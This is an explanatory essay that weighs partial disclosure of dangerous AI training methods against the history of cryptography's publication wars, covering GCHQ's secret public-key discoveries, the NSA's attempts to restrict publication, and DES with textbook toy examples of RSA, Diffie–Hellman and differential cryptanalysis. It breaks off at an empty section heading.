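# Partial disclosure of dangerous AI designs and the cryptography publication wars

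## What partial disclosure means

Partial disclosure means publishing some parts of a result, such as its existence or general theory, while withholding others, such as the working details. Cryptography has gone through many versions of it since the 1970s. Some researchers and governments now propose it for dangerous AI designs, meaning methods or architectures that would let someone build an AI system capable of large-scale harm. They hope to limit proliferation, the growth in the number of actors able to build or use a dangerous capability, while still telling scientists and officials enough to prepare.

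Suppose a laboratory finds a way to train a dangerous system with a hundredth of the computing power that earlier methods needed. Under partial disclosure, it publishes a paper that reports the reduction and explains the principle behind it, but withholds the data, settings, code and practical know-how. A government that restricts large training runs learns from the paper that its limit is now too high. A group that wants to build such a system learns that the reduction is possible and roughly where to look, but it still has to make the method work.

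Savings of this kind are routine, though usually smaller. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates ranging from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction each year in the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability. At the low end, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 120 in four years. At the high end, it would need fewer than three chips after two years. A government that regulates training above a threshold would have to keep lowering it, and dangerous training would eventually fit on small clusters that nobody monitors. If one consumer graphics chip were enough, controlling the hardware would probably stop working altogether, and knowledge of the method would be one of the few things left to restrict.

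### Training, weights and algorithmic insights

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of connected nodes. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. Training consists of showing the network examples and adjusting the weights when its output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides this work into stages. Pre-training exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the result with smaller, more selective datasets and with feedback that rewards good outputs. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, including computing power (known as compute), data and specialised staff. Anyone who obtains the finished weights can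 skip this development and needs only enough hardware to run the model.

An algorithmic insight is a technique or design knowledge that materially improves AI systems, as distinct from a trained model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, gives examples from every stage of development. The transformer, the network design behind most leading models, is an insight about what to train. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer further training, applies after pre-training. Other insights, such as prompting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, apply only when the model is in use.

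Someone who steals a model's weights can use that model immediately. Stealing an insight helps them build every later model better, but only if they have the compute, data and engineers to act on it, or a buyer who does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use RLHF as an example. A rival that obtained the technique before it was published would not have gained a model to run, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

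### Four layers

A laboratory can publish or withhold four layers of such a discovery.

| Layer | In the example | What a reader still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Existence result | The bare fact that training at a hundredth of the usual compute is possible | The idea, and everything that follows from it |
| General idea | The principle behind the saving | The details that make it work |
| Recipe | The data, settings, code and know-how | The compute and staff to carry it out |
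| Finished artefact | The trained weights, or working code | Hardware to run it |

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) divides the same range into finer steps, from basic insights through code and datasets to trained networks and easy-to-use tools.

Even an existence result can help a rival, because a research group that knows the saving is real no longer has to wonder whether it is spending years on a dead end. Outsiders can sometimes work out that such a result exists without any announcement, since some insights show in a system's behaviour, speed or test scores, though a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace. A bare announcement is hard to verify because the evidence for it is usually in the part the laboratory withholds. In some fields, the laboratory can solve this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that convinces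 a checker that a statement is true while revealing nothing else.

The laboratory in the example discloses the general idea and withholds the recipe. How much this protects depends on how hard it is to work out the recipe from the idea. Some insights fit in a few lines of pseudocode, so a competent reader who has the idea has nearly everything. Others take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement. Important insights can be short too. Participants in RAND's workshop pointed out that an insight as consequential as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call.

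A developer can also release a model's weights for download while keeping its training data and methods private, though it can never recall the weights. A developer who keeps the weights private but sells access to the model still exposes it to distillation, in which a weaker "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student acquires some of the teacher's abilities without anyone having stolen the teacher's weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples.

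Partial disclosure can also limit who receives information and when. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes standards of evidence for that field, describes a four-level "disclosure ladder". At one level, researchers share weights, prompts or test records with vetted outsiders under agreed terms. At another, they announce that they are withholding something and why, then release it once the risk has fallen or safeguards exist. The ladder is meant to let others check the evidence for a claim without giving the public a new capability. A laboratory that followed it could share a recipe with vetted outsiders while keeping it from the public, then publish it later.

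### Ciphers, keys and Kerckhoffs's principle

The "publication wars" were a conflict between the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, and researchers who wanted to publish cryptography openly. They lasted from the mid-1970s to about 2000, and much of the experience with partial disclosure that an AI policy could draw on comes from them.

A cipher is a method of turning a readable message into an unreadable one and back. A key selects one of the many ways in which the method can do this. In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, described a cipher as a family of reversible transformations, one for each key:

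E = T<sub>i</sub>M and M = T<sub>i</sub><sup>−1</sup>E

Here M is the message, E the enciphered text, and T<sub>i</sub> the transformation for key i. In a simple substitution cipher each letter stands for another, and the key is the list of replacements. There are 26! such lists, or about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>. A cipher with only one key would provide no secrecy, since anyone who knew the method could reverse it.

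Cryptanalysis is the attempt to recover a message or its key from the enciphered text without already having the key. A huge number of possible keys does not by itself prevent this. Patterns in English help an attacker break a substitution cipher, and Shannon estimated that about 30 letters of intercepted text normally leave only one plausible solution. Modern ciphers use keys made of bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of keys an attacker would have to try one by one. A design flaw can let the attacker skip most of that work, so a cipher's security depends on its design as well as the length of its key.

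August Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, published six rules for military ciphers in 1883. Under the second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should not depend on secrecy, and an enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, gives the modern form, in which security must lie only in the choice of keys and designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge. Shannon built his theory on the same assumption, which he called "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because a designer must expect an enemy to discover the system eventually.

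*Security by Obscurity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), gives two reasons why a key is a better secret than a method. First, people can use different keys at different times and places, so losing one does limited damage, whereas varying the method is hard. Second, a designer can calculate how much work it would take to guess a random key, but nobody can predict how hard it will be for an enemy to guess the method.

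None of this requires anyone to publish a cipher. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, accept that hiding how a well-built system works may make it harder to attack. They object to relying on obscurity as the main protection, and to the errors that go unnoticed when outsiders can't examine the system.

### Why the principle does not settle the AI question

Cryptographers' objection to security by obscurity does not necessarily apply to withholding an AI recipe. Kerckhoffs's principle concerns the system used to protect a secret. In cryptography, the secret is the message, so the cipher that protects it can be public. A dangerous AI design is like the message, because the design is itself the thing to keep secret. A laboratory could follow Kerckhoffs's principle fully by encrypting its recipe with a published cipher and a well-guarded key, and it would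 still have to decide whether to show the recipe to anybody.

The recipe also contains nothing that works like a key. After a leak, a cipher's users can change their keys, but a laboratory cannot disable a rival's copy of its recipe. CITP gives a similar military example. A navy sending a troopship across an ocean cannot encrypt the ship, so it has to keep the route secret, even if cryptographers object to relying on that kind of secret.

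Another reason cryptographers favour openness is that outsiders find flaws in a published cipher, which its designers then repair. How far this applies to AI is more contested. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises a 2004 article on the general problem by the legal scholar Peter Swire. He argued that secrecy does little for a defence that attackers can probe easily and repeatedly, because they learn from every attempt, but that it does more against a first attack. Disclosure helps defenders most when they are numerous, scattered and impossible to reach privately.

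Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers had borrowed their views on disclosure too readily from computer security, where a flaw usually has a patch. They contrast this with nuclear engineering, where a blueprint for a centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. Hall and colleagues are more encouraged by the record of computer security and want outsiders to be able to examine AI systems. But they find that an AI model's behaviour is inseparable from the data that trained it, whereas the design of a computer system is usually separate from the private data inside it. Their argument for scrutiny seems strong for a model that people already depend on, because outsiders can find faults that can then be fixed. It seems much weaker for a dangerous recipe, where the harm comes from the recipe working as intended.

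Shannon expected the enemy to learn a cryptographic system eventually, and that part of the cryptographers' thinking does apply to AI designs. An algorithmic insight exists in code, in documents and in the heads of staff who talk to one another and change jobs. Rivals may also discover it independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that some innovations give their owners an advantage for only weeks and others for years. Any judgement of partial disclosure therefore depends heavily on who could obtain the withheld part and how soon.

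### What to compare

Four facts make it possible to set a cipher of the 1970s beside a language model of the 2020s:

- **What the holder published.** This may be any of the four layers, and sometimes only part of one.
- **What the holder withheld.** A missing design rationale and a missing set of weights leave outsiders with very different work to do.
- **How long outsiders took to get the withheld part.** The route matters here, since independent rediscovery, a leak and a later release by the holder are evidence of different things. So does the starting point. Rivals who begin work when they read an announcement may need much less time than the total for which the holder was ahead.
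- **Who held the withheld part meanwhile.** A detail that the public lacks may be in the hands of one company, a government agency or a circle of approved partners.

The last two facts have to be read together. If the laboratory in the example keeps its recipe secret for eight months, by which time four rivals have worked it out, five actors can build the dangerous system. The laboratory has gained eight months of lead time, the interval between one party having a capability and a given rival having it, but nothing has stopped any of the five from building the system. Withholding the recipe may still have shut out weaker groups that could follow it but not discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to help most. If nobody else works out the recipe for twenty years, only the laboratory can build the system during that time, and a good deal depends on what it does with the recipe.

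## Public-key cryptography, found in secret and again in the open

Public-key cryptography lets two people who have never met or shared a secret send each other messages that nobody else can read. Most secure payments and connections on the internet depend on it. Staff at GCHQ (Government Communications Headquarters), the British counterpart of the NSA, discovered it between 1970 and 1974. The British government kept even the existence of the discovery secret until December 1997. University researchers in the United States independently reached the same results in 1976 and 1977 and published them. The case shows how long complete secrecy can last when outsiders have no hint to work from.

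### Three discoveries at GCHQ

Every cipher then in use required the sender and recipient to share secret information, usually a key, and somebody had to deliver it beforehand by a safe route. By the 1960s the armed forces needed so many keys that managing them had become a serious burden. James Ellis worked in the part of GCHQ that protected the government's own communications. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, a personal account written years later, he recalled that everybody, himself included, had thought a shared secret was unavoidable. It seemed obvious that if an interceptor knew everything the recipient knew, the interceptor could read the message too.

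Ellis changed his mind after reading a Bell Telephone report from 1944. Its unknown author proposed that the recipient of a telephone call should add random noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, but the recipient knew what he had added and could subtract it. The caller needed no secret, because the recipient took part in the encryption. Ellis wrote that he wondered in bed one night whether the same method could work for ordinary enciphered text, and that he proved it could in a few minutes.

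His proof uses three enormous look-up tables, M1, M2 and M3, and the enemy may own copies of all of them.

1. The recipient picks a random number k, looks it up in M1 to get a number x, and sends x to the sender.
2. The sender looks up x together with the message p in M2, which gives the enciphered text z, and sends z back.
3. The recipient looks up z together with k in M3, and finds p.

M3 always gives the right answer because whoever compiles it fills it in from M1 and M2. If the entries in M1 and M2 are in random order, an interceptor who has x and z can only search the tables entry by entry. With numbers 100 bits long, that means up to 2<sup>100</sup> entries. Nobody could build tables that large either. In his January 1970 report, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, Ellis claimed only an existence theorem. He warned that the gap between showing that something may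 be possible and doing it could be immense.

GCHQ took nearly four years to get from the idea of public-key cryptography to a working method. According to Cocks (2008), in *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography*, the agency's chief mathematician saw no objection in principle but could not think of an implementation, and several studies between 1970 and 1973 produced nothing useful. Clifford Cocks joined in 1973, after giving up a doctorate in number theory at Oxford. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he says a mentor asked him to find a mathematical operation that is easy to do and hard to undo. Multiplying two large prime numbers seemed to fit, and he had the basis of a method overnight, within six weeks of starting the job. He thinks it helped that he did not know how many colleagues had failed. His write-up of 20 November 1973, *A Note on 'Non-Secret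 Encryption'*, sets out the whole method in three short steps.

Cocks's childhood friend Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, followed two months later with *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974). It describes a scheme in which a message passes between sender and recipient three times. The sender enciphers it, the recipient enciphers it again, the sender removes his own layer, and the recipient removes the other. This works only if the layers can come off in either order, and it requires sending three bits for every bit of message. In the autumn of 1974 Williamson found a simpler way for two people to create a shared key in public, but he did not write it up until August 1976.

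### The open rediscovery

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University began circulating their paper "Multiuser Cryptographic Techniques" in January 1976 and presented it that June. They proposed giving each user a public key for encrypting messages and a private key for decrypting them, but they had no working example. By Cocks's account, Ellis remarked, "They are where I started in 1969." In July Ellis wrote in a classified paper that the two Americans had little idea how to get any further. In *Non-Secret Encryption*, the NSA historian Bomgardner calls this judgement premature and wrong. Diffie and Hellman published a working method that November in "New Directions in Cryptography". Ralph Merkle, who had started on the same problem independently as a student at Berkeley, joined Hellman's group.

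The method, now known as Diffie–Hellman key exchange, uses arithmetic in which only the remainder after a division counts. "Mod 23" means the remainder after dividing by 23. With very small numbers, it goes like this:

1. Alice and Bob agree in public on a prime number, p = 23, and a base, g = 5.
2. Alice picks the secret number 6. She computes 5<sup>6</sup> = 15,625, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23, and sends Bob the 8.
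3. Bob picks the secret number 15, computes 5<sup>15</sup> mod 23 = 19, and sends Alice the 19.
4. Alice raises Bob's number to her secret power: 19<sup>6</sup> mod 23 = 2. Bob does the same with hers: 8<sup>15</sup> mod 23 = 2.

Both have computed 5<sup>6×15</sup> mod 23, so both hold the number 2, which neither of them sent. They can now use it as the key for a conventional cipher. An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19, and needs to find which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 8 or 19 when divided by 23. The first six powers leave the remainders 5, 2, 10, 4, 20 and 8, in no obvious pattern. With a prime as small as 23, she can try every power. In practice the prime has hundreds of digits, and the method is secure only if there is no quick way to find the power.

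Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), looked for a way to produce the public and private keys Diffie and Hellman had described. Their method, RSA, appeared as an MIT memo on 4 April 1977.

1. Alice picks two primes, 5 and 11, and multiplies them to get N = 55.
2. She computes (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40 and chooses a public exponent, 3, that has no factor in common with 40.
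3. She finds a private exponent, 27, such that 3 × 27 = 81 is one more than a multiple of 40.
4. She publishes 55 and 3, and keeps 27 and the two primes to herself.
5. Bob enciphers the message 2 as 2<sup>3</sup> mod 55 = 8.
6. Alice deciphers it as 8<sup>27</sup> mod 55 = 2.

The last step works because 8<sup>27</sup> equals 2<sup>81</sup>. Dividing 2<sup>40</sup> by 55 leaves a remainder of 1, so 2<sup>80</sup> also leaves 1, and 2<sup>81</sup> leaves 2. Anyone who can factor 55 into 5 and 11 can work out the 40 and then the 27, so real RSA needs primes too large for anyone to recover from their product.

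The example also has a flaw. Since 8 is 2 cubed, an eavesdropper could recover the message by taking the cube root, without the private key. (The message 4 would be safer, because its cube, 64, is larger than 55 and becomes 9.) Real systems add random padding to short messages. Even with the complete method published, users still had some practical details to learn. Cocks lists attacks on small exponents and careless padding from 1985, 1990 and 1995.

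Cocks's 1973 method differs only slightly from RSA, and Ellis called the differences superficial. Cocks used N itself as the public exponent, which rules out pairs of primes such as 5 and 11, because 5 divides 11 − 1. The open researchers, however, had digital signatures, which GCHQ lacked. If Alice applies her private exponent to a message, anybody can use her public exponent to check that it came from her. GCHQ had been worrying about how users would know whom they were dealing with, and according to Cocks, Diffie and Hellman's paper showed Ellis a solution.

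### The Meyer letter and the Ithaca symposium

In July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and would soon host a conference on information theory. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) tells the story in Stanford Magazine. Meyer pointed out that US arms-export regulations covered encryption, and warned that the IEEE and its authors might face prosecution for publishing and "exporting" articles about it. He did not name Hellman, but he listed the journal issues in which Hellman's articles had appeared. "These modern weapons technologies, uncontrollably disseminated, could have more than academic effect," he wrote. He signed as an ordinary IEEE member, and *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) notes that he gave only his home address. Two reporters from the journal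 *Science* found that he worked for the NSA.

Hellman wrote a memo to Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, asking whether he and his students could go on publishing. He conceded that secrecy about cryptography had helped the Allies in the Second World War, but argued that companies and private citizens now depended on computers, so weak commercial cryptography had become a threat to national security. He added that he had tried to stay out of the NSA's way, but that its staff would not tell him which subjects to avoid.

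Schwartz replied that he thought publication was legal. Neither the executive order on classified information nor the Atomic Energy Act seemed to cover unclassified research on cryptography. The remaining danger was the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. A prosecutor might call a public talk an export of arms, though such a case could well fail under the First Amendment, and only a court could settle the question. Hellman recalls in SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA* that the penalty was about five years in prison. Schwartz told him informally that Stanford would defend him but could not pay his fine or serve his sentence.

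The conference opened at Cornell University in Ithaca, New York, on 10 October 1977, three days after Schwartz gave his opinion. Two of Hellman's students, Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present papers. Schwartz advised against it because Stanford would find it harder to justify paying a student's legal costs, and a long case would do more damage to someone starting a career. At first the students wanted to speak anyway, but they changed their minds after talking to their families. Hellman gave their talks while they stood on the stage, and nobody was prosecuted.

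By then there was little left to suppress. *Scientific American* had described RSA that August, and its inventors had offered their report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope to MIT, which drew 7,000 requests. The NSA had also missed an earlier opportunity when it reviewed and approved Rivest's application for the government grant that he later used to develop RSA. According to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, the wording was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat". After Ithaca the NSA turned to other means, including a voluntary review of papers before publication.

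### How far ahead GCHQ was

| Result | At GCHQ | In the open | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| RSA | Cocks, 20 November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 4 April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | Williamson, autumn 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | About 2 years |

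The last of these gaps is the least certain. Cocks supplied the date of autumn 1974 long afterwards, and Williamson's own note on the method, *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (Williamson, 1976), is dated 10 August 1976, only three months before Diffie and Hellman's publication. Historians also had reason to be wary of the story at first. *Going to war over prime numbers* (Campbell, 1999) reported that GCHQ had put retyped papers on the internet and would not provide the originals. But other sources give the claim good support. Bomgardner cites an NSA memo of 15 October 1976 that credits Williamson with a secret 1974 paper based on the same mathematical problem as Diffie and Hellman's method. Diffie accepts that GCHQ made the discovery independently, and the NSA acknowledged that he and Hellman had not seen any classified material.

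Open researchers got from the idea to a method much faster than GCHQ did. GCHQ took 46 months to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's note. In the open, key exchange followed five months after Diffie and Hellman presented the bare idea, and RSA ten months after. Some of the difference may be luck, but far more people could work on the problem once it was public, and Cocks's experience suggests that GCHQ's main difficulty was getting the problem to the right person. This is awkward for partial disclosure, because if GCHQ had published Ellis's proof in 1970 and kept only the working methods secret, outsiders might well have found those methods years sooner than they did.

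### What the head start was worth

GCHQ shared Cocks's method with its intelligence allies, so several governments secretly had it, but none of them seems to have used it much. GCHQ seriously considered building a system but concluded that it would cost too much, which defeated Ellis's purpose of saving money on distributing keys. Cocks still thinks GCHQ was right not to build one at the time. Williamson estimated in 1976 that a single key exchange would take about five minutes on a small computer of the day, though special hardware would be faster.

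Williamson had also "come to doubt the whole theory", because he could not prove that his method was secure. Campbell takes this as a sign of the harm done by secrecy, since Williamson could not ask the best people in the world for help, as an academic could have. This may overstate his isolation, because he had a number theorist of Cocks's ability for a colleague. But Williamson admitted that he did not understand the published work on computational complexity, the study of how much work a calculation requires, and he could hardly show his problem to the people who did. University researchers had no proof either, but they went ahead and tested one another's schemes by trying to break them. Merkle and Hellman built one such scheme on a puzzle about adding up numbers. Nobody at GCHQ had anticipated the scheme, and Shamir broke it in 1982.

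The NSA's internal view mixed alarm and indifference. In 1979 one of its mathematicians, Robert Kibler, predicted that "the technical advantage which we now enjoy will certainly be eroded". Boak (1981), in *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, a set of classified lectures for newcomers to the NSA, reports a consensus at the agency that unrestrained academic research could do harm. The main fear was that countries whose messages the NSA was reading would learn from the research and improve their ciphers. A less likely danger was that academics would find ways to break American ciphers.

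Yet Boak thought little of public-key cryptography. Its keys were about 1,000 bits long even for the shortest message, and a single transmission error made the whole text unreadable. A user who lost his private key would expose everything he had ever received. An impostor could supply his own public key and pose as somebody else. Signatures alone don't solve this problem, because the person checking a signature still has to know whose key it is. Boak told his audience that the agency was not ready to treat public-key cryptography as "a wave of the future", but he saw a possible use for it in sending new conventional keys to small groups of users. Public-key methods now do much the same job in internet connections for billions of users.

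The head start therefore did little to protect British or American messages. It could still have been useful if it kept foreign governments from protecting theirs, and Ellis defended secrecy on roughly those grounds, arguing that cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know least about it. But events after 1977 suggest that secrecy had not prevented much. Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director that summer, told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign governments and others adopted the new methods much more slowly than he had feared. "You had a supply but no demand for it," he said. Bomgardner likewise concludes that the agency continued to do its job successfully, often with help from academics. Both men speak for the NSA, and outsiders can't check which messages it could read. Still, they have no obvious reason to play down the damage, since the agency had argued at the time that publication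 was dangerous.

Secrecy probably delayed some people, including some on GCHQ's own side. Campbell spoke to a leading American designer of systems for verifying arms-control treaties, who needed a way to prove that data from a monitoring station was genuine. He first learned of digital signatures from *Scientific American* and started work at once. By 1986 RSA was running in American monitoring equipment around the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. The designer could have started more than three years earlier if GCHQ had published Cocks's method in 1973, and perhaps six years earlier if it had published Ellis's idea in 1970. It is unclear how much sooner the equipment would have been ready, because by Cocks's account even experimental public-key hardware did not appear until about 1980, and commercial products until about 1985.

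## DES and Skipjack, two ciphers with a part kept secret

GCHQ kept public-key cryptography entirely secret. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM designed for the US government in the 1970s, was partial disclosure in reverse. The government published every detail needed to build the cipher, while IBM and the NSA withheld the reasons for its design. The most important reason was to resist a method of breaking ciphers now called differential cryptanalysis. IBM knew the method by 1974, about sixteen years before outside researchers published it in 1990. That is more than twice GCHQ's lead on the idea of public-key cryptography.

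### How DES works

In the early 1970s a banking customer asked IBM to protect the messages that pass between cash machines and a central computer. A thief could tap the wire, find the message that authorises a payment, and send it to the machine repeatedly until the cash ran out. Don Coppersmith, who was on the IBM team that designed DES, describes this danger in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994).

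The National Bureau of Standards (NBS) wanted a single cipher for the government's unclassified data. The NSA usually did such work, but according to *Standing the Test of Time* (Landau, 2000), it was reluctant to design a cipher for the public because people who learned to attack it might then be able to attack the agency's other systems. NBS asked for proposals in 1973 and again in 1974, and chose IBM's after consulting the NSA. NBS published the design in 1975 and adopted it as a standard in 1977.

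DES enciphers 64 bits at a time under a 56-bit key. It splits each block into a left half L and a right half R, then mixes them in 16 rounds. Round i computes

L<sub>i</sub> = R<sub>i−1</sub> and R<sub>i</sub> = L<sub>i−1</sub> ⊕ f(R<sub>i−1</sub>, K<sub>i</sub>)

Here K<sub>i</sub> is 48 bits selected from the key. The operation ⊕, called XOR, compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. XORing with the same string twice restores the original, so a recipient with the key can run the rounds backwards.

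The function f stretches the right half to 48 bits by repeating some of its bits, XORs the result with K<sub>i</sub>, and passes it through eight substitution tables, called S-boxes. Each S-box turns six bits into four. The two outer input bits select one of four rows, and the four middle bits select one of 16 columns. In the first S-box, for example, the input 001010 selects the top row and column 5 (counting from 0). The entry there is 15, so the output is 1111. A fixed rearrangement then spreads the output bits so that each S-box affects several others in the next round.

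Everything in DES except the S-boxes is linear, so each output bit of those parts is an XOR of certain input bits. An attacker could break a wholly linear cipher by solving simultaneous equations. The security of DES therefore depends heavily on the numbers in the eight S-box tables, and IBM did not explain how it had chosen them.

### The suspected trapdoor and the Senate inquiry

Some critics feared that the NSA had put a trapdoor in the S-boxes, a hidden weakness that only the agency could use. Others objected that a 56-bit key was too short. Diffie and Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine with a million special chips could try every key in about a day, and that each key found would cost about $5,000.

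NBS held two workshops to answer the critics. At the first, in August 1976, its officials said that trying every key would take 17,000 years on their existing machines. Most participants thought that a special machine costing $10 million to $12 million could search all the keys in six months to ten years. The second workshop, in September 1977, concluded that DES was sound, but some participants complained that they could not assess it fully because IBM would not share all its design criteria. IBM replied that the NSA's tests had turned up sensitive information, which the agency had asked it not to discuss in public, an answer that probably did not reassure anyone who suspected a trapdoor.

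The US Senate's intelligence committee began an inquiry in late 1977. The full study was classified, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) gives its main conclusions on DES:

- The NSA convinced IBM that a smaller key was sufficient.
- It "indirectly assisted" in the development of the S-boxes.
- It certified that, to the best of its knowledge, DES had no statistical or mathematical weakness.
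- It did not tamper with the design. IBM invented the algorithm and made all the important decisions about it.

The committee added that most of the scientists it consulted thought DES more than adequate for at least five to ten years, and that the NSA had recommended DES to the Federal Reserve Board for transferring funds. The committee also found that Meyer had written his letter to the IEEE on his own initiative.

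Accounts differ on why the key was shortened. Landau reports that IBM said its engineers needed eight of the original 64 bits for error checking. But *Codes, Keys and Conflicts* (Landau, Kent and colleagues, 1994) lists the shorter key among the changes that the NSA recommended. The committee had interviewed both IBM and the NSA only a few years after the event, and its finding supports the second account. The NSA therefore probably did weaken DES in one respect, although anyone could see the weakness from the key's length.

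People inside the NSA seem to have thought well of DES. Boak told his classified audience in 1981 that it was "very strong" and that the agency still knew no attack better than trying all the keys. The NSA's director had approved it for some classified messages. Boak said the agency was not breaking DES. When asked whether it could, he answered, "I don't know; if I did I wouldn't tell you." A "no" would reveal an upper limit on the NSA's abilities and a "yes" a lower one, and either would help other countries judge their own ciphers. An agency that withholds both answers for this reason cannot settle a public argument about whether a cipher has a trapdoor, even when the cipher has none.

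### Differential cryptanalysis on a small S-box

Differential cryptanalysis is a chosen-plaintext attack, in which the attacker picks messages and gets somebody who holds the key to encipher them. The attacker works with pairs of messages and follows the difference between them, meaning their XOR. Adding the key does not change this difference, because the key cancels:

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

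An attacker can therefore know the difference between two inputs to an S-box without knowing either input. The difference between the outputs is less certain, but some values are much more likely than others. The top row of the first DES S-box, which turns four bits into four, is small enough to check by hand. Eight pairs of inputs differ by 1011:

| Inputs | Outputs | Output difference |
|---|---|---|
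| 0000, 1011 | 1110, 1100 | **0010** |
| 0001, 1010 | 0100, 0110 | **0010** |
| 0010, 1001 | 1101, 1010 | 0111 |
| 0011, 1000 | 0001, 0011 | **0010** |
| 0100, 1111 | 0010, 0111 | 0101 |
| 0101, 1110 | 1111, 0000 | 1111 |
| 0110, 1101 | 1011, 1001 | **0010** |
| 0111, 1100 | 1000, 0101 | 1101 |

The difference 0010 comes out for four of the eight pairs. Four other differences come out once each, and the rest never do.

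To see how this exposes a key, suppose a toy cipher XORs a four-bit message with a first key, applies this S-box, XORs with a second key, applies the S-box again, and XORs with a third key. The attack goes like this:

1. The attacker obtains the encryptions of all eight pairs of messages that differ by 1011.
2. Whatever the first two keys are, four of the pairs differ by 0010 when they enter the second S-box.
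3. The attacker guesses the third key, and uses the guess to work backwards through the second S-box for each pair.
4. The right guess gives the difference 0010 four times. Wrong guesses usually give it less often.

If the second key is 0001, for instance, one wrong guess gives 0010 three times, two give it twice, and the other twelve give it once or never. The right key gives it more often than any wrong guess, but only narrowly. An attacker uses many more pairs against a real cipher.

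With DES, the attacker has to predict differences through about 13 rounds. The best pattern that Eli Biham and Adi Shamir found involves three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round, and gets through each of those rounds with a probability of about 1 in 234. It has to get through six such rounds, so the attacker expects to need about 234<sup>6</sup>, or roughly 2<sup>47</sup>, attempts.

In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (19 July 1990), Biham and Shamir broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. Their attack was faster than trying every key for versions with up to 15 rounds, but not for the full 16. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Full 16-round DES* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) extended the attack to all 16 rounds by handling the first round better. The extended attack needs 2<sup>47</sup> chosen plaintexts, whereas trying every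 key takes up to 2<sup>55</sup> encryptions (a symmetry in DES halves the full 2<sup>56</sup>).

Coppersmith warns against comparing these numbers directly. An attacker can try keys on their own computer, but only a machine that holds the secret key can encipher the chosen messages. The attack needs about 140 trillion of these messages, or more than a million gigabytes of text. Differential cryptanalysis was therefore never a practical threat to DES, though it was a serious threat to several other ciphers.

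### What IBM knew in 1974

Coppersmith published the missing design criteria in 1994. He wrote that the IBM team had known about differential cryptanalysis, which it called the "T attack", as early as 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to resist it. For example, if two inputs to an S-box differ in one bit, the outputs must differ in at least two, so that a small difference spreads. For any input difference, at most eight of the 32 possible pairs may give the same output difference. A prediction about a complete S-box can therefore succeed at most a quarter of the time, compared with half the time in the toy example. The team also saw that an attacker's best hope would be a pattern of three neighbouring S-boxes, and chose the tables to make that pattern as unlikely as possible, which resulted in the 1 in 234 probability that Biham and Shamir faced.

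IBM kept quiet after talks with the NSA. According to Coppersmith, publishing the design criteria would have revealed the attack, which worked against many ciphers, and weakened the United States' lead in cryptography. The Wikipedia article *Data Encryption Standard* quotes Walter Tuchman, who also worked on the design. He recalled that the team numbered each document and locked it in a safe because the government considered the contents classified, and that he did this because he was told to.

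Coppersmith was defending his own work and admits to strong opinions about it, but Biham and Shamir's experiments support him. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) reports that almost any change to the structure of DES makes it much weaker. One rearrangement of the eight S-boxes reduces the number of chosen plaintexts the attack needs from 2<sup>47</sup> to about 2<sup>38</sup>. With random S-boxes, DES is very easy to break. Designers who had never heard of the attack are unlikely to have arrived at such resistant S-boxes by luck.

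This is good evidence that the secret part of DES made it stronger, but it does not rule out some other secret. When Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES that his team knew of, he refused to answer.

### An attack the designers seem to have missed

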